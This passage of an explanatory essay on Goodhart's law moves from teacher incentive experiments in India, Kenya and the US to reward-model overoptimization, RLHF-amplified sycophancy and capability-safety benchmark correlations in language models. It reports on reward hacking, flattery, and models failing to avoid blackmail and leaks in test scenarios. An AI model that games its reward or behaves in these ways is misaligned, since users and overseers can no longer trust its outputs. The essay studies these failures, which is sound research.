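After two years, the average gain in the two paid subjects was 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Schools that instead received an extra teacher or a grant for materials gained only 0.09, though the extra teachers and grants cost more than the bonuses.

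In Andhra Pradesh, social studies improved about as much as language did. Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* describes a common worry that high-stakes tests will have the opposite effect, with teachers cutting subjects such as social science to make room for reading and maths.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman think the gains in other subjects came from pupils' better reading and maths. Pupils who did better than expected in maths and Telugu also did better in science and social studies. Once the researchers accounted for this, being in a bonus school made almost no further difference. But they did not assign pupils to improve in Telugu, so the pattern could have another cause. One teacher usually taught every subject to a grade, and a teacher who started working harder might have improved all of them directly. Under either explanation, the bonus increased something that helped pupils across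 subjects.

Drilling alone doesn't seem to explain the gains. Pupils in bonus schools did better on repeated questions, on questions that had never appeared in an earlier test, and on questions that put a familiar idea in an unfamiliar form. They gained about as much on written-answer questions as on multiple-choice ones. But science and social studies are still school subjects with written tests. The experiment did not measure curiosity or creative thinking, so it can't show whether teachers gave up either.

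It is less clear what the teachers did differently. Inspectors who arrived unannounced found 25 percent of teachers absent in the bonus schools and 23 percent in the others, a difference that could easily be chance. They also saw no more teaching in the bonus schools than in the others. In interviews, though, 64 percent of teachers in bonus schools said they had prepared their pupils specially for the tests, compared with 32 percent elsewhere. Sixteen percent said they had taught extra classes outside school hours, compared with 5 percent elsewhere. An inspector who watched half an hour of a lesson would have missed those classes. The teachers who mentioned them also tended to have pupils who improved more, which makes their answers more credible.

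### Kenya: prizes for exam results

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, studied a similar scheme in western Kenya with much less encouraging results. The education ministry had chosen 100 primary schools as especially in need of help, and a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers at 50 of them, selected at random, for two years. The prizes depended on the average score of all pupils in grades 4 to 8 on the district's exams. Twenty-four schools won each year, and their teachers received goods such as a suit, a tea set or bed linen, worth between 21 and 43 percent of a month's salary.

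As in India, the organizers tried to prevent teachers from excluding weak pupils. They counted a missed multiple-choice exam as a score of 15 out of 100, less than the 25 or so that guessing would earn. They counted a missed English essay as zero. The exams cost families about $2, and many pupils skipped them.

By the second year, the prize formula gave the program schools a score 0.22 standard deviations higher than the comparison schools. But two thirds of this gain came from getting more pupils to sit the exams. If p is the share who sit them, T their average score and σ the standard deviation of scores, a small change in the formula is

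(T − 90/7)/σ × (change in p) + p/σ × (change in T).

The number 90/7 is the average score for an absent pupil, who gets 15 in six subjects and zero in the seventh. With T = 38, σ = 12.2 and p = 0.59, a rise of 7 percentage points in exam attendance adds 0.14, while the rise of 1.66 points in the scores themselves adds only 0.08. The extra pupils who took the exams were already enrolled, because the dropout rate had not changed.

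The charity also gave pupils its own exams, which did not count toward the prizes. In the second year, these were mostly fill-in-the-blank, while nearly all the district exams were multiple-choice. Scores rose by about 0.14 standard deviations on the district exams but did not rise on the charity's. Pupils in program schools improved more on multiple-choice questions than on other questions, which suggests that they had learned not to leave a question unanswered.

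Teachers were absent about a fifth of the time, and the prizes did not change this, how much homework pupils reported, or how teachers behaved in lessons. But head teachers reported more exam preparation sessions. When Glewwe and colleagues asked the teachers, 75 percent said they were setting more homework because of the prizes, which the pupils' reports contradict. This is a reason to be careful with the Indian interviews too, although the Indian researchers asked teachers in schools without bonuses the same open question.

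After the prizes ended, the gain on the formula disappeared. Fewer pupils had a teacher urging them to sit the exams, and participation fell back to the level of the comparison schools. The effect on learning is less clear. Glewwe and colleagues concluded in an early version of their study that pupils had lost their gains. They were more cautious in the published version, because the remaining gain of about 0.08 on the district exams is so uncertain that pupils could have kept all of their improvement or none of it.

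The Kenyan results show little or no improvement in broad learning, but no decline either. If exam preparation had displaced much good teaching, scores on the charity's exams should have dropped.

### Does slack explain the difference?

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Andhra Pradesh | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers absent without rewards | 23% | about 20% |
| Reward | Cash for each point gained | Prizes for 24 of 50 schools |
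| Average reward, as a share of yearly pay | about 3% | about 1.3% |
| Rewarded exams after two years | +0.22 | +0.14 |
| Unrewarded exams after two years | +0.11 and +0.18 | −0.02 |
| Clear change in absence | No | No |

The Kenyan figure of 1.3 percent averages the prizes over winners and losers. Some of the most obvious slack was in teacher attendance. Absence was about equally common in both places, and neither scheme reduced it. In another Indian experiment that Glewwe and colleagues cite, paying teachers for attendance did work, so incentives could have reduced these absences. Teachers who are paid for scores can apparently find ways to raise them that take less effort than coming to school every day.

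Muralidharan and Sundararaman found no sign that the bonuses in India had a larger effect in classes whose teachers were absent more often. We would expect a larger effect there if the bonuses succeeded because teachers had been idle. They did find that better-educated and better-trained teachers responded more strongly, even though education and training made no clear difference in schools without bonuses. Teachers with spare time also need to know how to use it to help students learn, and Glewwe and colleagues suggest that Kenyan and Indian teachers may differ in this.

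Teachers who turn up every day can still slack by teaching half-heartedly. This kind of slack may well have left room for improvement in India, because the bonuses raised scores in four subjects without raising attendance. But nobody measured it in Kenya well enough to show that teachers there had less of it.

Bonus design explains part of the gap. In India, individual bonuses raised scores by 0.28 after two years and group bonuses by 0.15, close to the 0.14 from Kenya's group reward. With a group reward, a teacher gets only part of the benefit of her own work, and a typical Kenyan school had 12 teachers, compared with three in India. The Kenyan formula also let teachers increase their reward by persuading more pupils to sit the exams, an easy alternative to teaching. In India, about the same share of pupils missed the tests with and without bonuses.

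The studies' different results may be due as much to their tests as to the design of the incentives. The Kenyan researchers looked for improvement in the same subjects on an exam with a different format, while the Indian researchers looked for it in different subjects. Glewwe and colleagues note that some of the Indian questions were multiple-choice, so practice at taking tests might have helped in science as well. Gains were similar on written answers, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but those gains were measured in maths and Telugu, not science.

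The difference between the countries could also be smaller than it looks. The 95 percent range for the Kenyan effect on unrewarded exams runs from about −0.14 to +0.11, and the Indian estimate for science, 0.11, is also uncertain. Chance could plausibly explain the difference between these two results, but it is less likely to explain India's larger gain in social studies.

How long the schemes ran can't easily explain the difference, since both sets of results come from the second year. Teachers' expectations might explain it, because the Kenyan scheme was explicitly temporary, while the Indian teachers heard that theirs would probably continue. Social Programs That Work, a review of policy experiments, reports a gain of 0.25 in maths three school years after the Indian schools entered the trial, so the effect did not vanish once the scheme was familiar. Only tests given well after the last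 payment can show whether the learning outlasts the bonuses.

### When more is at stake

Both experiments offered fairly weak incentives, worth a few percent of a teacher's pay. American schools have faced much stronger ones. According to *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, a summary from the economics research organization NBER, teachers in California could earn up to $25,000 for large increases in scores. In some other states, a school's entire staff had to reapply for their jobs after years of very bad results.

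In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt looked for cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools. To detect it, they combined unexpected swings in a class's scores with suspicious patterns in its pupils' answers. They estimate that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year, and that fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected its frequency.

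In the multitask model, cheating is an extreme kind of drilling that raises the score a lot and teaches nothing. It takes so little time that it need not displace real teaching. But it damages the score as a proxy for learning. A high score no longer shows that pupils have learned anything, so a school may not notice which of them need help.

Jacob and Levitt warn particularly about incentives with sharp cut-offs. Near a cut-off, changing a few answer sheets can decide whether a teacher is rewarded or punished, whereas under the Indian formula it would have earned her a few hundred rupees. Researchers found two cases of cheating in India and one in Kenya, but outsiders supervised the exams in both countries. Supervision may therefore explain the low numbers as much as the modest rewards do.

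Glewwe and colleagues review other American studies, which suggest that large gains on a rewarded test can be mostly specific to that test. In Kentucky, a reward scheme raised scores by an estimated 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that counted, but by much less on another test. In Virginia, school districts served higher-calorie lunches on days of important tests. These comparisons were not randomized, and the schools differed from those in India and Kenya in many ways besides the strength of the incentive.

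High stakes don't always have such results. A program in Israel based prizes on each teacher's own results and offered much more money than an earlier program there, and weak students' pass rates in the final school exams rose by an estimated 7 to 18 percentage points. In two randomized trials of performance pay, in New York and Tennessee, test scores did not change. That could mean the teachers had little slack, but it could equally mean they didn't know how to raise scores or didn't find the bonuses worth the effort.

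### Choosing teachers by their results

Performance pay can also change who teaches. In Andhra Pradesh, teachers who had supported performance pay beforehand later got better results, so Muralidharan and Sundararaman suggest that it could attract good teachers to the profession. Glewwe and colleagues doubt that this would matter much in Kenya, where people already queue for teaching jobs.

A school that selects teachers this way relies on a correlation across teachers between raising test scores and providing other goods, as a breeder relies on correlations across animals. Jackson's *What Do Test Scores Miss?* (2018) found that this correlation is weak for some important goods. He compared ninth-grade teachers' effects on test scores in North Carolina with their effects on behaviour, which he measured by absences, suspensions, course grades and whether pupils moved up a grade on time. Teachers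 who were good at improving one were only slightly more likely to be good at improving the other. Adding the effects on behaviour to the effects on test scores also improved predictions of which teachers' pupils would finish high school.

If the correlation were 0.2, for example, about 56 percent of the teachers in the top half for raising test scores would also be in the top half for improving behaviour, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. A school that hired by test scores would improve behaviour a little but pass over many of the teachers who improve it most.

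## Reward models: true quality rises, peaks and falls

The school experiments compared two or three levels of reward. With a language model, researchers can measure true value at dozens of points during a single optimization run, enough to plot the whole curve.

A language model gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability, and developers want good answers to be more probable. They can't ask a person to judge every answer, so they show people pairs of answers and record which one each person prefers. From thousands of these choices they train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. Training adjusts the scores so that the probability of people preferring answer a to answer b is roughly

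1 / (1 + exp(−(score of a − score of b))).

The reward model's score is the proxy. The true value is how people would judge an answer themselves, and the omitted goods are whatever the model failed to learn about their judgement.

There are two common ways to optimize against the score. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score, which leaves the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the model in many small steps that make high-scoring answers more likely.

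### A gold model in place of people

Collecting enough human judgements to trace a curve is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and they treated its scores as the true value. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these choices. They then optimized a language model against each one. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell.

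They measured optimization by how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of

log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

over the answers that the new model gives. It is zero if the two models are identical, and large if the new model often gives answers that the old one would hardly ever give. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculate it as log n − (n − 1)/n, which *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) treats as an upper bound. Their distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, so d is about 1.2 for the best of 10 answers and 3.2 for the best of 60,000.

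Two formulas fitted the average gold score, R, counted from zero at the start:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well, which makes it more convincing than one chosen after seeing all the results.

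The curves describe averages over many prompts, and scores on single prompts are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a much higher proxy score, but its gold score was −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a higher gold score than the sponge answer.

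### Where the curves peak

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where its height is α²/(4β). It is back at zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve has slope α − β − β log d, so it peaks at

d = exp(α/β − 1),

with a height of β · exp(α/β − 1).

Take two invented reward models, both with α = 1. The first has β = 0.25 and the second β = 0.125:

| n | d | Gold score, β = 0.25 | Gold score, β = 0.125 |
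|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.91 |

With the first model, true quality peaks at n = 147. With the second, it would peak at d = 4, which takes about 24 million answers per prompt, so a developer using that model would never see true quality fall. At n = 2, the two models are almost impossible to tell apart.

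In the real experiments, α and β both changed smoothly with reward model size for best-of-n, and a larger reward model gave a higher peak. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size, so the differences between sizes came from β. The peak is very sensitive to β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

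The values of d for the two methods aren't comparable. Reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same improvement, partly because some of the movement is unrelated to the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

With the same reward model, a language model of 6 billion parameters improved less than one of 1.2 billion, as we would expect if the larger model, which started out better, had less slack. But both peaked at almost the same d, so the smaller gain didn't come with an earlier fall. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes.

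More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the reward models were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't change the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score they reached grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises by only 40 percent over that range. This formula fitted the results clearly better than growth in proportion to M or √M, though plain log M fitted equally well with noisy comparisons and the smallest reward model.

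They also derive how far to optimize. The KL divergence should grow in line with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. For best-of-n, n can grow roughly in proportion to M. Their theory limits how much anyone can gain from M comparisons, but it doesn't imply that true quality falls. If the proxy equaled the expected true value given the data, true quality would level off at worst. True quality therefore falls only if the reward model misjudges some answers in a way that better use of the same data could have avoided.

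### What the early slope can predict

For best-of-n, the initial slope is α. If β stays the same, doubling α doubles the distance to the peak and quadruples its height. But the peak's position also depends on β, so the initial slope isn't enough to locate it. The initial slope is even less useful for reinforcement learning, because the fitted formula has an infinite slope at d = 0 and, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, probably fails there.

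The early slope does have a simple meaning. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, consider a gentle push that multiplies each answer's probability by exp(t × its proxy score), with t small. In terms of the distance d used here, the gain in true quality is approximately

A·d + B·d², where A = √2 × correlation × standard deviation of true quality.

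The correlation between proxy and true quality is measured among the starting model's answers, so it predicts the early effect of optimization very well. B depends on what the high-scoring answers are like, and two proxies with the same correlation can have different values of B. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reaches a similar result for flattery. Weak optimization changes how often flattery occurs roughly in proportion to the covariance between flattery and the reward, while the effect of best-of-n with a large n depends on how common flattery is among the highest-scoring answers.

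*Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares proxies that rank either the best or the worst answers backwards and are otherwise correct. The effect is easy to calculate. The table gives the average true quality of the chosen answer as a percentile of the starting model's answers:

| Ranked backwards | Correlation with true quality | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 25 | Very large n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 67 | 80 | 96 | 100 |
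| Worst half | 0.75 | 62.5 | 78 | 96 | 100 |
| Best half | 0.75 | 62.5 | 66 | 54 | 50 |
| Best tenth | 0.998 | 67 | 80 | 93 | 90 |

The two half-wrong proxies have the same correlation and do equally well at n = 2. As n grows, one improves towards the best possible answer, while the other peaks at n = 3 or 4 and ends up no better than an answer picked at random. The proxy in the last row has a nearly perfect correlation, but under strong optimization it still does worse than the proxy that gets the whole bottom half wrong.

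Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Then each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of true quality on average, however high the score goes. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of noise can't make true quality peak and then fall, though noise with heavier tails may behave differently. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after extra length stops helping.

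### Running into the boundary

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) studied why true quality starts to fall in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, using decision problems small enough to analyse completely, such as finding a way across a grid. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. They describe each policy by how often it leads to each pairing of situation and action, with later steps counting for less. The sets of frequencies that policies can produce form a solid with flat faces, called the feasible set.

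A reward function corresponds to a direction through this solid. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true one, moving straight along it raises both rewards. Eventually the path hits a face and turns to follow it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which may lower the true reward. The path turns again at each further face, and the true reward could start to fall at any of these turns.

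A manager who maximizes x on the disc in the first section goes through the same two stages. He gains value while there is slack, then may lose it as he moves along the edge. The solid has many more dimensions, but true quality starts to fall for the same reason.

Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in optimizing a proxy reward, and the true reward fell at some point in 19.3 percent of them. In the rest, it never fell, even when the proxy was optimized all the way, so a fall is far from inevitable. The 19.3 percent isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail, because the researchers made their proxies by mixing the true reward with a random one in different proportions, and they counted any drop, however small.

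This explanation leads to a rule for stopping in time. If a developer is confident that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, he should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance is less than sin θ times what it would be without a boundary.

On the disc, the proxy x and the true value x + y are 45 degrees apart, and sin 45° is about 0.71. Each unit of movement adds one unit of x inside the disc, but only sin φ on the edge at an angle φ above the x-axis. The manager should therefore stop on reaching the edge if φ is below 45 degrees, and otherwise continue along it until φ equals 45 degrees. For all four starting points in the first section's table, this rule stops the manager at the highest value on the path.

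The rule works so well here because the true value is the worst case it guards against. If the true value were instead x + 0.2y, so that y mattered much less than the manager feared, he would get 0.85 by stopping at 45 degrees when he could have had 1.02. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but it reduced the reward by an average of 10 to 44 percent, depending on the type and size of the problem.

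The rule also requires a limit on the angle θ. If the developer sets this limit too low, he may lose as much as he would without the rule. For a language model, he would have to estimate both the angle and the frequencies of a vast number of actions. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expert judgements to estimate the angle, but this requires some of the work that the reward model was meant to avoid.

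### Overfitting and fresh judgements

Overfitting is a much older example of the same curve in machine learning. A model trained on a finite set of examples usually gets better at predicting new cases at first. With further training, it may fit chance features of those examples, and its predictions for new cases get worse even as its score on the old ones improves. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law. The proxy is the score on the training examples, and the true value includes performance on new cases.

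The usual remedy is to set some examples aside and stop when the score on them gets worse. This works because that score measures the true value directly and is easy to compute. With a reward model, the equivalent would be to have people judge new answers throughout the optimization. Setting aside some of the original comparisons isn't enough, because they involve the starting model's answers, and the optimized model may give very different ones.

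Developers often subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward instead. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping early. It kept the model closer to its starting point but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

Developers can also use fresh judgements to train a new reward model. If they cover a distance d in k equal rounds and retrain the reward model before each, the fitted curve implies an extra gain of βd · log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. The formula must fail for large enough k, because it implies unlimited gains from ever shorter rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested retraining with a gold model and found that later reward models were harder to over-optimize, but the improvement began to level off after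 three rounds.

### People and checkable answers in place of a gold model

Later experiments have reproduced the peak in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too. However, the judge in that study was GPT-4 rather than people. The evidence from human judges covers separate parts of the curve.

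Choi and colleagues tested the first part with human ratings of texts such as summaries and translations. They estimated A and B from some of the texts and used them to predict the gain on the rest. The predictions were more accurate with both terms than with the slope alone. But the largest push they checked had d = 0.32, which is weaker than choosing the better of two answers. When they actually trained a model, the gain was only about half what the idealized push would give, and they measured it with a reward model rather than human ratings.

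Meta pushed further with users of its chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which messages would get a heart emoji. Across ten versions of the chatbot that nobody had optimized for hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users sent them. The researchers then trained three otherwise identical versions with different weights on this score:

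| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Slightly lower |
| 0.3 | +28% | Lower still |

Hearts had not peaked at the largest weight, so the proxy still worked for what it was built to predict. The losses were in goods it left out. Han and colleagues had generally found hearts and helpfulness to be positively correlated, but pushing harder for hearts lowered both helpfulness and safety scores. Those scores come from other reward models, so they are only indirect evidence of what users lost.

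A product team at Meta seems to have gone past a peak. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for chatting with fictional characters. The reward model usually scored a new version's answers higher than the old version's in 50 to 65 percent of cases. For version 12 the figure rose to 70.7 percent, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9 percent in a randomized test with real users. The previous version had raised engagement by 18.2 percent. A second reward model, trained on conversations from inside the company, scored version 12 higher in only 43.7 percent of cases, which could have served as a warning. The team then set a ceiling of 65 percent on the first reward model's figure, and engagement grew again. The versions also differed in other ways, so the ceiling is a rule of thumb. Engagement is also a proxy for how much good a chatbot does its users.

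When questions have checkable answers, we don't have to trust a judge to measure true quality. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with a reward that turned out to be almost uncorrelated with accuracy. Over three early points in training, accuracy fell from 50 to 44 to 33 percent while the proxy reward rose. The test had only 84 questions, so the first drop could be chance. But on 320 other questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had got right before training, and got only four right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy showed no sign of an early rise, which fits the formula for A, since weak optimization gains nothing if the correlation starts at zero.

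In other cases, true quality doesn't fall. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) works out the accuracy of best-of-n when a checker only accepts or rejects each answer. Suppose 30 percent of the model's answers are correct, and the checker accepts 80 percent of the correct ones and 10 percent of the wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or 77 percent, are correct. Accuracy rises from 30 percent with one answer to 62 percent with four and 77 percent with 16, where it levels off. Sampling more answers can't lower accuracy, because the checker doesn't rank the accepted answers.

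With an imperfect proxy, true quality can therefore peak and then fall, level off, or fall from the start. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) adds the possibility that it first falls and then rises. For the accept-or-reject checker, the plateau depends on the checker accepting wrong answers at a constant rate. That assumption is reasonable for best-of-n, because the model doesn't change. Reinforcement learning changes the model and could make the kinds of wrong answer that the checker accepts more common, in which case accuracy might fall.

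## Language models: what improves with capability and what does not

In the reward-model experiments, developers optimized single models for a score, and true quality often fell eventually. Comparisons between different models look much more reassuring. A model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at coding and general knowledge too. *Benchmark correlations*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

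### One factor behind most benchmarks

Researchers often summarize these correlations by the share of all variation that the first principal component captures. If n benchmarks all have the same correlation ρ with one another, that share is

(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 among 12 benchmarks across 96 versions of recent models. The first principal component captured 79.4 percent of the variance. If every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of exactly 0.79, it would capture 81 percent. A large first component is therefore mostly another way of describing a high average correlation.

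*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reports that one factor explained nearly 80 percent of the variance across 77 models, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent across 156 models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports only about half, perhaps because Epoch used more varied benchmarks and had to estimate missing scores.

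The remaining components are much smaller. In Ruan and colleagues' data, the second mainly reflected mathematics and coding, the third mainly reflected programming, and the first three together captured about 97 percent of the variation. Epoch's second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Most were versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". Epoch thinks it reflects Anthropic's priorities, which would make it a difference in the mix of abilities.

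Much of the common factor seems to come from model size and the computing power used in training. Ruan and colleagues found that, within each family of models, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of that computing power. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concluded that the dominant factor in an older set of scores was apparently a stand-in for model size, since it disappeared when he modelled size separately.

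Release dates matter too, because a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. After adjusting for date, that factor explained 59.6 percent of the variation benchmarks have in common, down from 74.5 percent, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so whatever improves one improves the rest. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything. Scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent world an omitted good improves only if someone funds work on it. Epoch considers Claudiness weak evidence for the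 contingent world, since the effort that made Claude good at agentic coding did not make it exceptional at advanced mathematics.

### Which safety tests rise with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. They took 12 ordinary benchmarks, put the scores on a common scale and used the first component as each model's capability score. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer. These are some of the results for up to 26 chat models:

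| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | +0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | +0.33 |
| GCG | Resists an automated attack on its safeguards | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
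| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's view | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they examined closely tracked capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

With 26 models, chance would produce a correlation stronger than 0.39 in either direction about one time in twenty, so the results for Discrim-Eval and GCG could easily be due to chance. The correlation for weapons knowledge is clear but unsurprising, because a model that learns more biology also learns more that could be misused.

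Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge tend to rise with capability, while scores on tests of behavior may not. For example, a model can recognize flattery and still flatter. They warn against relying on this distinction without measurements, because plausible arguments were unreliable for predicting which benchmarks correlated with capability.

A benchmark that combines two goods in one score can also create a correlation. A well-calibrated model is right 90 percent of the time when its stated confidence is 90 percent. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, so lower is better. A model that is right 90 percent of the time and always gives 90 percent as its confidence scores 0.09. A model that is right 95 percent of the time but always gives 100 percent scores better, at 0.05,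 even though it is overconfident. Ren and colleagues found that, across language models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score and 0.20 with a measure of calibration alone.

Later studies also found little connection between capability and how safely a model behaves. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safe behaviour and how highly people rate a model's answers. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared general knowledge in models from 2024 and 2025 with several kinds of behaviour. Models with more general knowledge were better at completing customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44).

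The second result may not hold generally. When Wang and colleagues expanded the comparison to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16, and among models from the same developer it averaged −0.14. The estimates are uncertain enough that the original and expanded results could reflect the same relationship. In another comparison, two safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models.

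One of those two benchmarks, AgentHarm, asks models to carry out harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the second-lowest score on a test of graduate-level science. It may have refused many of the tasks or tried them and failed, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. A model that fails for lack of skill would become more dangerous as it improved.

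It is also unclear whether there is a general factor for safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalysed eight of the benchmarks from Ren and colleagues' study and found that many correlated very weakly with one another, apart from three tests of resistance to attacks. But *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) examined 37 behaviours within a single framework and found that they formed a general factor. Using one framework might contribute to this, much as a proud manager may rate everything about his plant highly.

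### Training one model harder

Suppose a small model knows the answers to 60 percent of questions and a large one knows 80 percent. When either doesn't know, it admits this half of the time and guesses otherwise, and one guess in ten is right. A developer then trains the small model to give as many correct answers as possible, with no penalty for wrong ones, so it learns always to guess:

| | Correct | False | Admits not knowing |
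|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 62% | 18% | 20% |
| Large model | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| Small model after more training | 64% | 36% | 0% |

Of the two original models, the one that gives more correct answers also gives fewer false ones, because it knows more. Training the small model toward correct answers raises its share of correct answers by two percentage points but doubles the number of false ones. This extra training does not change what the model knows.

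The correlations are more useful to a developer who plans to use the same recipe with more computing power than to someone who trains a finished model toward a particular score. Many existing models differ in the computing power used to train them, and Ruan and colleagues found that the common factor rose with it in each family. Training a finished model toward a score instead changes what the model does with the knowledge it has.

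Some evidence suggests that further training can harm goods it does not target. Ren and colleagues found that chat models had an average calibration error 11.5% higher than base models, which had not yet gone through chat training. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports that safety fell as specific capabilities improved in models with the same design and size. Tests of 32 models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) suggest that safety may also suffer when developers continue training a model after its first stage, or train it to imitate another model.

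The losses may have been avoidable. Developers may change several things between versions, and they may not have tried to preserve safety. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* recommends making safety an explicit constraint or goal in later training, much as dairy breeders eventually added fertility to their index.

### Inconsistent and systematic errors

Two models can each answer 70 percent of questions correctly but err in different ways. One has a 70 percent chance of getting any given question right, and its wrong answers vary. The other always gets the same 70 percent right and always gives the same wrong answers to the rest. If a user asks each question 25 times and keeps the most common answer, the first model will be right more than 98 percent of the time, while the second will still be right 70 percent of the time.

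Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured these two kinds of error by asking models the same questions many times, usually at least 30. They used the standard decomposition

error = bias² + variance,

where bias is the systematic part and variance the inconsistent part. Their main measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of the error that comes from variance. They wanted to know whether advanced AI would fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically.

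On science questions, coding tasks and safety tests, the inconsistent share of errors was larger where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When Hägele and colleagues compared answers to the same question, the longer ones were also more inconsistent, though about equally accurate. This suggests that the pattern is not only due to harder questions usually needing more reasoning.

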